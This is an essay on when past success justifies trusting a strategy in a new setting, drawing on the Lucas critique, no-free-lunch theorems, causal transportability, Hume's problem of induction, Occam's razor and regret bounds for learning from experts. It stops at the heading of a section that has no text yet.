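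Lucas called the forecasters' success unquestioned and expected it to improve, partly because they kept adjusting their equations to fit recent errors. But he claimed that comparisons of different policies using these models "are invalid regardless of the performance of these models over the sample period". Good forecasts showed that the relationship held while policy was made in the usual way, not that it would hold under a new policy.

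A policy's effect can depend heavily on what people expect. Lucas estimated that an investment tax credit might be about 4.5 times as powerful if firms expected it to last for a year on average and then disappear for five as it would be if they expected it to be permanent, since firms would hurry to invest while they could. He thought more realistic assumptions about delays would reduce the ratio somewhat. He still believed economists could forecast how people would respond to a policy rule if the government announced it and people understood it. Such a forecast relies on a theory of what people are trying to do, as well as on the old correlation.

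People can respond to a rule that makes decisions about them without changing the relationship the rule relies on. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) analyses one such case, in which people change their own characteristics but the link between those characteristics and results stays the same. Suppose a bank finds that applicants with savings repay their loans more often, and begins to favour them. If applicants respond by saving, and saving makes them better able to repay, only the mix of applicants has changed. The bank can correct for that by reweighting its past data, although the correct weights now depend on its own rule and it may not know them until people have responded. If applicants instead borrow the savings from a cousin for a week, the relationship between savings and repayment changes too.

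### Success that wears away its own causes

A strategy can also undermine itself by working. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply, so each successful use makes later uses slightly less likely to work. Suppose that at first one infection in 1,000 is resistant, and that heavy use of the drug doubles the odds of resistance every year. Over the first five years the drug works in more than 99% of cases, but those treatments help spread resistance, and in the eleventh year the drug works in only about half.

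Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of the polycrisis*, use antibiotic resistance to illustrate a general pattern in which a practice helps people at first, spreads, does harm that is hard to see, and becomes difficult to give up. They list 14 possible traps of this kind for humanity, including dependence on fossil fuels, and judge that 12 may be at an advanced stage. The count deserves little weight, because the list came from workshops and questionnaires at their own research centre and they present it as a first step. But the pattern itself is familiar from Russell's chicken, whose meals kept it fed while also fattening it for slaughter.

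### What more successes can add

We can now calculate how much a long record is worth to someone who is unsure whether the mechanism still operates. Let h be the chance that it has changed in the new problem, and q the chance that the strategy will succeed even so. If the mechanism has not changed, we can use Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in a row. Putting the two possibilities together, the chance of success is

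(1 − h)(n + 1)/(n + 2) + hq.

Suppose that h and q are both 0.5. The formula gives a chance of 0.745 after 100 successes and 0.750 after 10,000. Further successes cannot raise the chance above 0.75, because its upper limit is 1 − h(1 − q). Lowering h from 0.50 to 0.49 after the first 100 successes would raise the chance by as much as the extra 9,900 successes, and a morning spent finding out how the strategy works could easily lower h by that amount.

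| Past successes, with q = 0.5 | h = 0.5 | h = 0.1 | h = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.708 | 0.875 | 0.913 |
| 100 | 0.745 | 0.941 | 0.985 |
| 10,000 | 0.750 | 0.950 | 0.995 |

Further successes are still useful when h, the chance of a changed mechanism, is small. If h is 0.01, going from 100 to 10,000 successes cuts the chance of failure from 1.5% to 0.5%. After about 200 successes, most of the remaining risk comes from a possible change in the mechanism. If h is 0.5, this is true from the first success.

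The formula keeps h fixed as n grows because h concerns whether the new problem differs from the old ones, and we would expect the same results on the old problems either way. More successes of the same kind, even 10,000 of them, are therefore almost no evidence about h. They should make us more confident that nothing has changed if the change might have happened already and would have shown up in the results. Where success weakens its own causes, each success makes a change more likely, so h rises with n.

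### Learning how often mechanisms change

One reply is that we could estimate h from a track record too, by counting how often mechanisms have broken down in the past. Suppose the maker of the clinic's drug has introduced it in 98 new towns, and it has worked as well in each as in the towns before. Laplace's rule, applied to towns instead of patients, gives a 1/100 chance that the drug will work differently in the next town. We could then set h to 0.01 and use the third column of the table.

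An estimate of h = 0.01 is reasonable for another ordinary town. But suppose the company now wants to use the drug in a hospital ward for people whose immune systems have failed. The drug may have worked in every town partly because patients' immune systems finished off the infection. The results from the 98 towns support h = 0.01 for the ward only if moving there is the same sort of step as moving to another town. Let g be the chance that it is a different sort of step, and suppose the mechanism would fail to carry over in half of such cases. Then h = (1 − g)/100 + g/2, which is 0.108 when g = 0.2.

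Counting towns has still helped. It has brought h down from 0.5 to about 0.11 and raised the chance of success, after 100 cures, from 0.745 to 0.937. But a hundred times as many towns would leave h at 0.10, for the same reason that more patients could not raise the chance of success beyond 0.75. Everything now depends on g. We could try to estimate g from how often earlier steps turned out to be of a new sort, and then we would have to ask whether this step resembles those. At each level the inference has the same form as the argument from past success, and it needs the same kind of premise. (Hume's claim that experience cannot vouch for reliance on experience without going in a circle is a more general relative of this problem.)

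### When every history is equally likely

The no-free-lunch theorems, which the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert first proved in the 1990s, show how much we can infer from a record without any such premise. Clifton and DiGiovanni cite them to argue that a heuristic's future performance depends on the distribution of future problems, no matter how well it did before. The theorems concern mathematical rules for learning from data, but *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald 2021) includes a case small enough to write out in full.

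Someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on the mornings before. There are eight possible histories of the three mornings. A prediction rule specifies a guess for each of the seven records the eater might have so far: nothing, T, N, TT, TN, NT or NN, so there are 2^7, or 128, possible rules. The table gives the number of wrong guesses for three of them, all of which guess T on the first morning.

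| History | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday | Always tasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Each column contains one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3. The other 125 rules have the same totals because, for any rule, exactly one history produces a given pattern of right and wrong guesses, such as right, wrong, right. Each morning, the oatmeal has to match the guess or differ from it as the pattern requires. There are eight patterns, so each rule produces each pattern once across the eight histories. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule will be wrong half the time on average.

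Suppose "same as yesterday" has been right on the first two mornings, so the oatmeal was tasty on both. Only TTT and TTN are left, and the rule will be right in the first and wrong in the second, so its perfect record doesn't help predict the third morning. Trying several rules and keeping whichever has done best doesn't help either, because that is also a way of using past mornings to make a guess, and so is already one of the 128 rules.

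Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares two scientists who choose between prediction methods by testing them on data they have set aside. One keeps the method that did best, and the other keeps the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, they do equally well on unseen cases. Wolpert finds it hard to imagine anyone choosing the second procedure, but he thinks the preference for the first reflects an assumption about which problems occur in the world, and that nobody has managed to state this assumption precisely. One proposal is to learn which problems occur by recording how methods have performed on real ones. Wolpert answers that this is itself learning from data, so another no-free-lunch theorem applies.

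The theorem's weak point is the equal weight it gives to every history. This amounts to certainty that a fair coin toss decides, independently each morning, whether the oatmeal is tasty. Sterkenburg and Grünwald endorse an older criticism that this describes a universe in which learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that all methods of learning are equally good there. Laplace instead spread his belief evenly over the possible chances of success. On his assumption, TTT and NNN have a probability of 1/4 each and the other six histories 1/12 each. After two tasty mornings, the chance of a third is then 3/4. Over the three mornings, "same as yesterday" makes 1.17 wrong guesses on average and "opposite of yesterday" makes 1.83.

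Wolpert does not claim that all problems are equally likely, and he later described the assumption as a tool for proving other results. In earlier work, however, he argued that anyone who prefers one method has to show that the world favours it, because just as many possible distributions of problems favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this counts distributions equally, just as the original theorem counted histories equally, and that Wolpert has to justify this assumption for the same reason. That seems right, so the theorem gives no reason to believe that past success is worthless.

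But rejecting the equal weights doesn't tell us which weights to use. Wolpert points out that showing the real distribution is uneven doesn't by itself tell us which method to choose. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker version of his result, that any rule based only on the data does badly in some situations where another rule does well. If the cook makes one large pot of oatmeal to last all three days, "same as yesterday" is a good rule. If two cooks take turns and only one of them can cook, expecting the opposite of yesterday works better, so it helps the eater to find out how the meals are being made.

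## Reasons to expect a success to carry over

Clifton and DiGiovanni ask for a reason before anyone trusts a record, and learning how the oatmeal is made gives the eater that kind of reason. They allow the reason to be rough, as it is for gut feelings about people and share prices. But they do not say how similar the old and new mechanisms have to be, or how anyone could check before trying the strategy.

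### When to trust a gut feeling

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) examined when intuition can be trusted. Kahneman was known for studying the errors of intuitive judgement, while Klein studied experts, such as fire commanders, whose intuitions were often excellent. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions. The environment must be predictable enough for there to be something to learn, and the person must have had a good opportunity to learn it through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They also concluded that how an intuition feels is not a reliable guide to its accuracy.

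An environment can be predictable in this sense and still involve a lot of luck. A good poker player loses many hands, but better bets pay off more often, so players can learn to make them. Share prices are harder to predict. *Expertise*, a chapter of course notes, explains that if markets are efficient, buyers will already have pushed up the price of any share that public information suggested would rise. People's moods and characters seem to meet both conditions fairly well. Someone who misreads a colleague's mood often finds out within hours, and most adults have been corrected this way thousands of times.

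Both conditions concern the environment where a person acquired the intuition, so they don't cover whether a new problem offers the cues that the intuition relies on. A poker player who has spent twenty years learning to read her opponents' faces meets both conditions, and her sense of who is bluffing is very useful at the table. When she plays online, the cards are no less predictable and she has had just as much practice, but she can't see her opponents' faces.

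### Bismuth and wax

The philosopher of science John Norton argued more generally in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) that no universal rule separates good inductions from bad ones, and that facts about the subject matter make a particular induction good. Suppose a chemist melts a few samples of bismuth and each melts at 271°C. She can infer that other samples will do the same, because bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties. If she melts the same number of wax samples and each melts at 91°C, an inference of the same form is poor, because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

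On this view, we should ask what a record is a record of before asking how long it is. One careful measurement of bismuth is a good guide to the next sample, but examining a hundred candles from one shop reveals little about the wax used in another. The commuter who counted only snowy evenings also relied on a local fact, that snow delays trains.

People can have good support for the mechanism premise without being able to say what the mechanism is. Chemists in the nineteenth century used melting points to identify substances, long before physics could explain why a substance melts at a particular temperature. They had good reason to think that whatever fixed the melting point of one sample of a substance fixed it for the next.

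### Moving a success rate to new hills

Most records are less uniform than bismuth, because they mix easy and hard cases. Suppose a mountain rescue team looks for lost hikers by starting where someone last saw them and following the nearest stream downhill. It finds 95% of them before dark in clear weather, but only 40% in fog. Nine in ten of its past searches were in clear weather, so its overall success rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40%, or 89.5%. The team now moves to hills where only two searches in ten will have clear weather. If the method works as well as before in each kind of weather, the team's expected success rate there is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40%, or 51%.

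Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call the equation behind this calculation a transport formula. With x for the situation (here the weather), a for the strategy and y for the result, it is

P*(y | do(a)) = Σ P(y | do(a), x) P*(x),

where the sum runs over all the situations and an asterisk marks the new hills. In words, we take the old success rate in each situation and weight it by how common that situation will be. The expression do(a) means that the team uses the strategy on every search, whether or not it would have chosen to. If team leaders used to save the stream method for searches that looked promising, the 95% and 40% are too high for searches in general. An experiment that chose the method at random would avoid this.

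The arithmetic is the same as the clinic's when it reweighted its cures by age. Pearl and Bareinboim also explain what justifies combining success rates from one place with weather from another. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and add a marker pointing at every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two places. For the rescue team, a marker points at the weather, but none points at whether the team finds the hiker. Leaving that marker out assumes that the mechanism is the same in both places, which allows the old success rates to carry over. If every variable needs a marker, there is no reason to think the two places share any mechanism, and nothing learned in one can be used in the other.

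The stream method works because lost hikers tend to walk downhill. Suppose hikers in the new hills carry phones and climb to look for a signal when they are lost. The last row of the table gives invented success rates for that case.

| | Searches in clear weather | Success in clear weather | Success in fog | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old hills | 90% | 95% | 40% | 89.5% |
| New hills, hikers walk down | 20% | 95% | 40% | 51% |
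| New hills, hikers climb | 20% | 30% | 10% | 14% |

The formula gives 51% in both lower rows. In the last row the weather figures are correct, but P(y | do(a), x), the chance of success in given weather, differs from what it was in the old hills. Neither more weather data nor a longer record from the old hills would reveal the mistake.

A second example from Pearl and Bareinboim shows that the assumption can fail even when the treatment works the same way everywhere. Researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to predict its effect in New York. The effect depends on age, but they have recorded only language skill, which is correlated with age and has no effect of its own. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the treatment cures 80% of young people and 40% of old people, and that half of the people in Los Angeles are old. Suppose also that 80% of the old people there and 20% of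 the young people score high on language. The cure rate in Los Angeles is then 48% among high scorers, 72% among low scorers, and 60% overall.

In New York, 65% of people score high, and reweighting by language skill gives a cure rate of 56.4%. But perhaps New Yorkers are no older, and the young ones learn sooner, so that half of the young score high. The true cure rate is then still 60%. Or perhaps three quarters of New Yorkers are old, which would also produce 65% high scorers, and the true rate is 50%. The reweighted figure is wrong in both cases, and we can't tell from language scores alone whether it is too high or too low. As Pearl and Bareinboim put it, whether a result carries over is a causal question and not just a statistical one.

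*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) provides a mechanical procedure that takes a finished diagram and finds a formula for carrying a causal effect over whenever the diagram allows one. But people have to use their knowledge of the subject to decide where the markers go, and they are often reluctant to state those decisions. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer "to declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because listing what might go wrong looks prudent, whereas an explicit assumption invites criticism. An argument from past success can likewise avoid criticism by leaving out the mechanism premise.

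### The extrapolator's circle

To find out where lost hikers go in the new hills, the rescue team could search along the streams a few dozen times and count how many searches succeed. But then it would know how well the method works there and would no longer need its old record. Philosophers call this problem the extrapolator's circle. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) describes its general form. Suppose that X causes Y through Z in one population, and we want to know whether X causes Y in another. To make sure the mechanism is the same, we might check that X causes Z there and that Z causes Y. But if we can check both, we have already answered the question without using the first population.

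Skipping the check is risky because populations can differ in how a strategy affects them, as well as in their mix of cases. In an example of Khosrowi's, extra lessons help students in one school system review their classwork. In another system, children look down on students who take extra lessons, and those students lose confidence and do worse. Adjusting for how many students take extra lessons would then move the prediction in the wrong direction and make it less accurate.

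The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed a way out of the circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). He suggested first working out the mechanism in the population we know well, then comparing the two populations only at the stages where they are likely to differ. If several of those stages lie along one path, checking the last one may be enough.

His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from a mould that grows on food. It causes liver cancer in various animals, although the effect varies greatly with how each species metabolises it. People who had eaten it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, another major cause of the disease. So researchers needed to know whether the poison goes through the same metabolic process in humans. In Khosrowi's account of the example, the process has five stages between exposure and cancer, and humans and animals are likely to differ at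 only two. One of these is the last stage before cancer, which any effect of the poison has to pass through. If changes in exposure produce the expected changes at that stage in humans, the earlier stages must be passing the effect along, whether or not they work as they do in animals.

In the same way, a householder who turns on a tap and gets water learns that the pipes are connected without opening the walls. Steel's method escapes the circle because it checks only part of the route from aflatoxin to cancer in humans. The evidence for the rest, including the final step, comes from the animal experiments. The method can support the conclusion that aflatoxin causes cancer in people, but not an estimate of how much cancer it causes. Khosrowi notes that the philosopher Julian Reiss doubts whether the researchers escaped the circle in this case.

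Khosrowi's own objection matters more to someone with a new problem. Steel's researchers were explaining something that had already happened, so they had data on people who had eaten the poison, some of whom had developed cancer. Anyone using a strategy for the first time has no such data. Suppose free mosquito nets have reduced malaria in one region, and an aid agency wants to know whether they would do so in another. The nets have to hang over beds to work, and in some places people have used them for fishing. If nobody in the new region has ever received a net, statistics from the region cannot show how people there would use nets or whether the nets would prevent malaria.

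The agency can still study parts of the mechanism separately. It can catch mosquitoes in the new region and test whether the insecticide kills them. It can also ask people what they would do with a free net. Khosrowi thinks they could answer reliably under some conditions, but he warns that there is often good reason to doubt such answers, partly because people may overestimate how well they would follow instructions. Asking works less well where people cannot know the answer, as when parents are asked how much better their children would do at school after treatment for worms. But even partial checks are better than assuming that the two regions are alike. The rescue team could similarly ask hikers, before anyone is lost, what they would do if they were.

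### Finding one difference is enough

Some philosophers hold that nobody can reliably extend a causal claim to a new population without evidence about mechanisms. Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, reject this. They think such evidence can show that we should not extend a result, but is much less able to show that we should.

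To justify extending a result to another population, we would need to compare the two populations at most of the stages where they might differ, and we usually don't know what those stages are. Even if they match at every stage, some other mechanism may cancel the effect. For example, extra exercise makes soldiers on fixed rations lose weight. It burns just as many calories in people who choose their own meals, but it also makes them hungrier, and if they eat more, they may even gain weight. By contrast, we need only one important difference to conclude that a result doesn't carry over.

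One example is a nutrition programme in Bangladesh. According to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, a similar programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu had taught mothers how to feed their children better, and fewer children were malnourished afterwards. In Bangladesh the teaching had little effect, because in many families men did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided who ate what. Someone who knew this about Bangladeshi families could have predicted the poor result without knowing anything else about how the programme worked.

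Pérez-González and Iranzo argue that a second difference is very unlikely to make up for the first, because it would have to compensate exactly in something as complicated as a body or a society. That is true if we want the new result to equal the old one, but people relying on a track record usually just want the strategy to keep working reasonably well, and partial compensation might be enough for that. Pérez-González and Iranzo conclude only that a relevant difference means the old record is no longer a good reason to expect success. They accept that the strategy may still succeed for other reasons.

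Pérez-González and Iranzo's rejection of mechanisms as indispensable is compatible with Clifton and DiGiovanni's view, because the two pairs mean different things by "mechanism". Pérez-González and Iranzo mean specific findings about how a cause works, such as those from autopsies or laboratory studies. They point out that statistics can reveal which groups respond differently without any such findings, and that a mechanism may behave differently outside the laboratory. They still require the two populations to be alike in whatever respects affect the result. Clifton and DiGiovanni ask for a reason to believe something of that sort, and the reason can be vague.

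### Success under many conditions

The strongest alternative to studying how a strategy works is to check whether it has worked in very different places. If it has, it has had many chances to fail, and someone may reasonably trust it without knowing how it works.

Success in varied environments is better evidence that a strategy will carry over than success in similar ones, and we can estimate how much better. Suppose there is an even chance that the strategy depends on some feature of its surroundings that nobody has noticed. If it does, each new environment has a chance d of lacking that feature, and the strategy fails there. After the strategy has succeeded in k environments, the odds that it depends on the feature fall from 1 to (1 − d)^k. If the environments are so different that d is 0.5, ten successes lower the chance that it depends on the feature from 50% to about 0.1%. If they are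 so alike that d is 0.01, ten successes lower the chance only to 47%, and it would take about 690 to lower it to 0.1%.

The statisticians Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned this idea into a method in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (2016). Suppose that in one seaside town, the number of swimmers and the sales of ice cream both predict how many people drown. Data from that town may not be enough to tell which predictor to rely on elsewhere. A second town taxes ice cream heavily, so people there buy less of it, but just as many swim and drown. Only the relation between swimmers and drownings is the same in both towns. The method tries every combination of predictors and keeps those whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment (here, each town), allowing for chance. Predictors that appear in every combination it keeps are probably causes.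 If the environments hardly differ, the method keeps many combinations, which may have no predictor in common, and it then identifies no causes.

This method doesn't require knowing how people drown, but it assumes that the differences between the towns don't directly affect drownings. If a third town hires lifeguards, fewer people drown there for any given number of swimmers, so even the relation between swimmers and drownings won't hold there, no matter how many towns without lifeguards it held in before.

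Traditional practices are perhaps the best examples of trusting a record of success without an explanation. Bitter cassava, a root that feeds many people in the tropics, can release cyanide. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, then leave the solid part for two more days before baking it. Boiling alone would remove most of the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness. A cook does better to copy her mother than to trust only what she can understand, because she might well otherwise stop at boiling, and would then slowly poison her family over several years without connecting their illness to the food.

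Her mother's routine has a varied record, covering many households, fields and seasons. But cassava roots contain more cyanide in a drought. If the tradition is old enough to have come through severe droughts, the cook can trust it in the next one. If it isn't, she has less reason to. She would have no reason to trust it with a different poisonous root, since washing may not remove a different poison. A varied record is a reason to trust a strategy in a new case if that case falls within the range of conditions the strategy has already met.

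That question is hard to answer without some idea of which kinds of variety matter. Every new case falls outside the old range in some respect, such as its date, but most of these differences have no effect. The mayflies that laid their eggs on asphalt had a record of success across different rivers, seasons and climates over millions of years. But the one feature that would matter on the road, whether a strongly polarising surface was water, had hardly varied, so d in the calculation above was close to zero for that feature. Their long success was therefore no evidence that the strategy would work when such a surface was not water.

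People can do better than mayflies by choosing what to vary. According to EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide for people who run field experiments, the best evidence that a result will generalise comes from deliberately varying a condition that might change the effect, then applying the findings to the conditions in the new place. The rescue team could ask volunteers to climb out of sight during a practice search. One such exercise would reveal more about the stream method's weak point than years of searches for hikers who all walked downhill.

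Buckmann and Şimşek (2016) point to evidence that simple decision rules serve people and animals well in a wide range of decisions, and to studies in which such rules did surprisingly well against standard statistical methods. This varied record is a better reason to try a simple rule on an unfamiliar problem than a thousand successes on one problem would be. But researchers can count errors only in cases with known answers, so these comparisons, however many subjects they cover, don't include decisions whose results nobody will ever be able to check.

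### Sandwiches and mushrooms

If the premise is so hard to establish, it may seem puzzling that even everyday decisions, such as eating lunch, can be justified. Someone eating a sandwich can't list every way it might kill her, and she hasn't compared how it will affect her with how yesterday's did. DiGiovanni discussed this puzzle in 2025 in work on unawareness, which means not having thought of some possible consequences of an action, or having thought of them only in outline. He gave two reasons why everyday decisions can be justified despite unawareness.

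DiGiovanni gives two reasons to expect success in everyday matters to carry over. The first is that we understand the mechanisms of everyday things well enough, and constant feedback corrects our mistakes. We know roughly what bread and cheese do inside a body, so it would be arbitrary to suppose that some hidden process will make a particular cheese sandwich deadly. The second reason applies even to things we don't understand. People have solved countless everyday problems, and what surprised them was usually a small variation on what they had believed, seldom a complete reversal. He thinks we can extrapolate from such a record as long as we have no particular reason to think the new case is different. Someone who has no idea how aspirin works can take one for a headache on this basis.

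He calls the support from such a record strong but defeasible, meaning that further information could overturn it. Seeing no sign of a difference means less if the person would have been unlikely to notice one. People from Southeast Asia who have moved to North America or Australia have sometimes picked death caps, which can destroy the liver, after mistaking them for the paddy straw mushrooms they had gathered safely for years at home. The two look very similar when young. These people had a long record of success and saw nothing to suggest that the mushrooms were different, but a local mushroom picker could have told them that they were.

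## Whether past success can justify relying on past success

DiGiovanni's case for everyday extrapolation rests partly on a record of its own, that of people's past success with ordinary problems. A sceptic can ask why that success should continue, and if the answer is that it always has, the sceptic can ask again. Clifton and DiGiovanni state this problem in a few lines of their post. Written out in full, it goes like this:

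1. A strategy's record is a reason to use it on a new problem only if we have some reason to believe that what made it work is still operating.
2. If our only reason for that belief is that our way of forming such beliefs has been right before, we are relying on another record.
3. That record also needs support, so we need a reason to believe that whatever made us good judges of mechanisms is still operating.
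4. If every reason we give is a record, we must either come back to one we have already used or go on to new ones for ever.
5. So anyone who is justified in relying on a record must have some reason that is not itself a record.

Suppose a landlord trusts a plumber because the plumber's repairs have always lasted. He expects the next repair to last too, because the pipes in that house are copper, like the pipes in the earlier jobs. He can see that the pipes are copper, but he can't see that all copper pipes behave alike. If he believes this only because his hunches about plumbing have usually been right, he needs a reason to trust his hunches about this house.

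### Hume's circle

David Hume gave the original version of this argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), and a shorter one nine years later. Henderson reconstructs it in *The Problem of Induction*. Bread has always nourished us, and we expect the next loaf to do the same. Hume asked what reasoning leads us to expect this. It can't be the kind that proves theorems, because we can imagine without contradiction that the next loaf will look the same and poison us. The alternative is reasoning from experience, but Hume argued that all such reasoning assumes the future will resemble the past, so using it here would be "taking that for granted, which is the very point in question".

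Hume concluded that habit, rather than reason, leads us to expect the next loaf of bread to nourish us. He did not advise abandoning such expectations, and he thought this natural instinct might serve us better than reasoning would.

Someone who sets aside Hume's question by assuming that nature is uniform still has to say which regularities will continue. Henderson gives the example of a person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far. That person will still turn 40, even if nature is perfectly uniform. The philosopher Nelson Goodman found a more troubling example. Let "grue" describe anything that is green if someone observes it before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Before that date, every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue. Going by the number of emeralds alone, we have as much reason to expect those we find afterwards to be blue as green. Russell's chicken had the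 same problem, because its past meals fitted both a farmer who would always feed it and one who would feed it only until he killed it.

Some philosophers infer that Hume's circle is actually a chain. If each induction relies on a particular fact about its subject, as Norton holds, then that fact can be supported by a different induction, which relies on a different fact. Norton thinks the chain ends harmlessly. Samir Okasha has suggested more cautiously that even an endless chain may be less bad than a circle. This is reassuring about bismuth, because a chemist who has to defend her belief that samples of an element melt at the same temperature can point to a great deal of other well-tested chemistry. The reassurance is weaker for a problem unlike any that people have faced, because the next link would have to be an untested fact.

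### Principles that do not rest on success

Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that the justification must ultimately rest on what they call non-pragmatic principles, which we accept because on reflection we cannot deny them, rather than because following them has worked. One is that hypotheses deserve more weight if they make our observations more probable. Another is that we should defer to people who know much more than we do and reason at least as well. A third is Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve more weight.

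"Do what has worked before" could itself be such a principle. They find it poorly motivated, because nobody ultimately cares about success at past, local goals. A more promising idea is that Occam's razor supports it indirectly, since "this strategy works everywhere" is a simpler hypothesis than "this strategy works in the old cases and fails in the new one". They are sceptical of this too, and doubt that plausible principles will often recommend simple extrapolation from past cases, but they say little about why.

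A rough calculation supports their doubt. Suppose we halve the starting weight of a hypothesis for every extra yes-or-no choice needed to state it. Suppose also that the new problem differs from the old ones in 32 ways, any one of which might make the strategy fail. Picking out one of the 32 takes five yes-or-no choices, so each hypothesis with an exception gets 1/32 of the weight of the hypothesis that the strategy works everywhere. Together, the 32 hypotheses with exceptions weigh as much as the simple one, so the strategy has only an even chance of working. Past results don't change these odds, because all 33 hypotheses imply the same results in the old cases.

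Other knowledge can further strengthen the case against extrapolation. "The farmer always feeds chickens" is shorter than "the farmer feeds chickens until they are worth killing". But someone who knows that farmers have to make a living would need a complicated story to explain why this one feeds chickens without profiting from them, so the simplest account of everything she knows includes the farmer eventually killing them.

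Occam's razor is also hard to defend by its record. Clifton and DiGiovanni cite Yudkowsky's remark that "Occam's razor works up to October 8th, 2007 and then stops working" fitted all the evidence at the time as well as "Occam's razor works". We prefer the second hypothesis because it is simpler, which already relies on the razor. The philosopher Kevin Kelly avoids this circularity by arguing that only a method that prefers simpler hypotheses reaches the truth in the long run with the fewest changes of mind. That may be a good reason to start with the simple hypothesis, but it doesn't make that hypothesis likely to be true of the next case.

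### What readers objected

Some readers of *Winning isn't enough* doubted that anyone held the view it argued against. One wrote that they couldn't tell whom it seemed to be arguing with. Another knew of nobody who thought that avoiding dominated strategies, which are certain to turn out worse than some alternative, was enough to decide what to do. This reader also disliked the use of phrases such as "we often encounter claims" without naming anyone who had made them.

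The authors replied that arguments from dominated strategies are a standard way to defend norms of rationality, and granted that they should have cited some. They pointed out that they had quoted possible examples of the claim about past success, and said that it seemed too common among their readers to need much evidence.

The readers had a point, because hardly anyone would say, if asked, that a track record is enough regardless of what caused the successes. Lewis, whom the post quotes, explicitly gave a reason why the old and new problems were alike. But people can leave out the mechanism premise without holding a mistaken theory of justification. The NASA officials who were reassured when flights with eroded O-rings returned safely probably had no theory about track records.

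A reader on the EA Forum, where the post also appeared, made the deeper objection that the supposedly non-pragmatic principles are pragmatic, because we would drop any of them that tended to give wrong answers. Experience could turn us against Occam's razor, but being willing to drop a principle if it fails is different from having evidence that it will keep working. Yudkowsky's example shows that the record so far can't supply that evidence unless we also rely on the razor.

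### Learning by trial

The strongest reply to the regress is mathematical. In some settings, a learner who keeps relying on whatever has worked will do nearly as well as the best available strategy, without any beliefs about why strategies work. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes one such setting, called prediction with expert advice, in which a learner watches a class of "experts", which can be people, formulas or strategies, and uses their performance to make its own predictions.

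In the simplest case, 1,024 forecasters answer a series of yes-or-no questions, and one of them is never wrong, but nobody knows which one. The learner follows the majority of those who have not yet made a mistake. Whenever that majority is wrong, the learner eliminates at least half of the remaining forecasters. After ten such mistakes, only the perfect forecaster can be left, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes, however many questions there are.

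That result assumes that at least one strategy will always be right. To avoid this assumption, researchers compare the learner with the single strategy that did best in hindsight. Each round, every strategy has a loss between 0 and 1. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the best strategy's total loss.

The simplest method is to follow the leader, which means always using the strategy with the best record so far, but it can do very badly. Suppose a town has two roads to the station, and every morning most drivers take the one with the better record, so that road jams while the other stays clear. Over 1,000 days, a driver who follows the leader is stuck in traffic almost every day. She would have been stuck on only about 500 days if she had always taken the same road, whichever one she chose.

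She can avoid this by spreading her trust. Each strategy starts with a weight of 1, and after each round she multiplies its weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small number that sets how quickly she learns. She then averages the strategies' predictions using these weights, or, where she can't average, picks a strategy at random with a probability in proportion to its weight. If there are N strategies and T rounds, her expected regret is at most

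√((T/2) ln N).

The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at N and never falls below the weight of the best strategy. After T rounds, that strategy's weight is e^(−ηL\*), where L\* is its total loss. By a standard inequality, a round in which the learner's expected loss is ℓ multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). If the learner's expected losses add up to L, then e^(−ηL\*) is at most N × e^(−ηL + Tη²/8). Taking logarithms gives L − L\* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8. The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N/T), where it equals the bound above.

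| Rounds, with ten strategies | Most regret in total | Most regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 10.7 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 | 34 | 0.034 |
| 100,000 | 339 | 0.003 |

For the roads to the station, the bound over 1,000 days is 19, so the driver can expect at most about 519 days in traffic instead of nearly 1,000. The bound grows slowly as strategies are added, because it depends on the logarithm of N. Over 1,000 rounds, increasing the number of strategies from ten to 1,000 raises the bound from 34 to 59.

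The bound holds for every possible sequence of losses, including one designed by an enemy. This is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems because the best available strategy may be no better than tossing a coin. In that case, low regret means only that the learner does not do much worse than a coin toss. The bound gives no protection in a single round, such as when someone must choose once among ten strategies, because nobody can lose more than 1 in a round anyway.

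### When the best strategy changes

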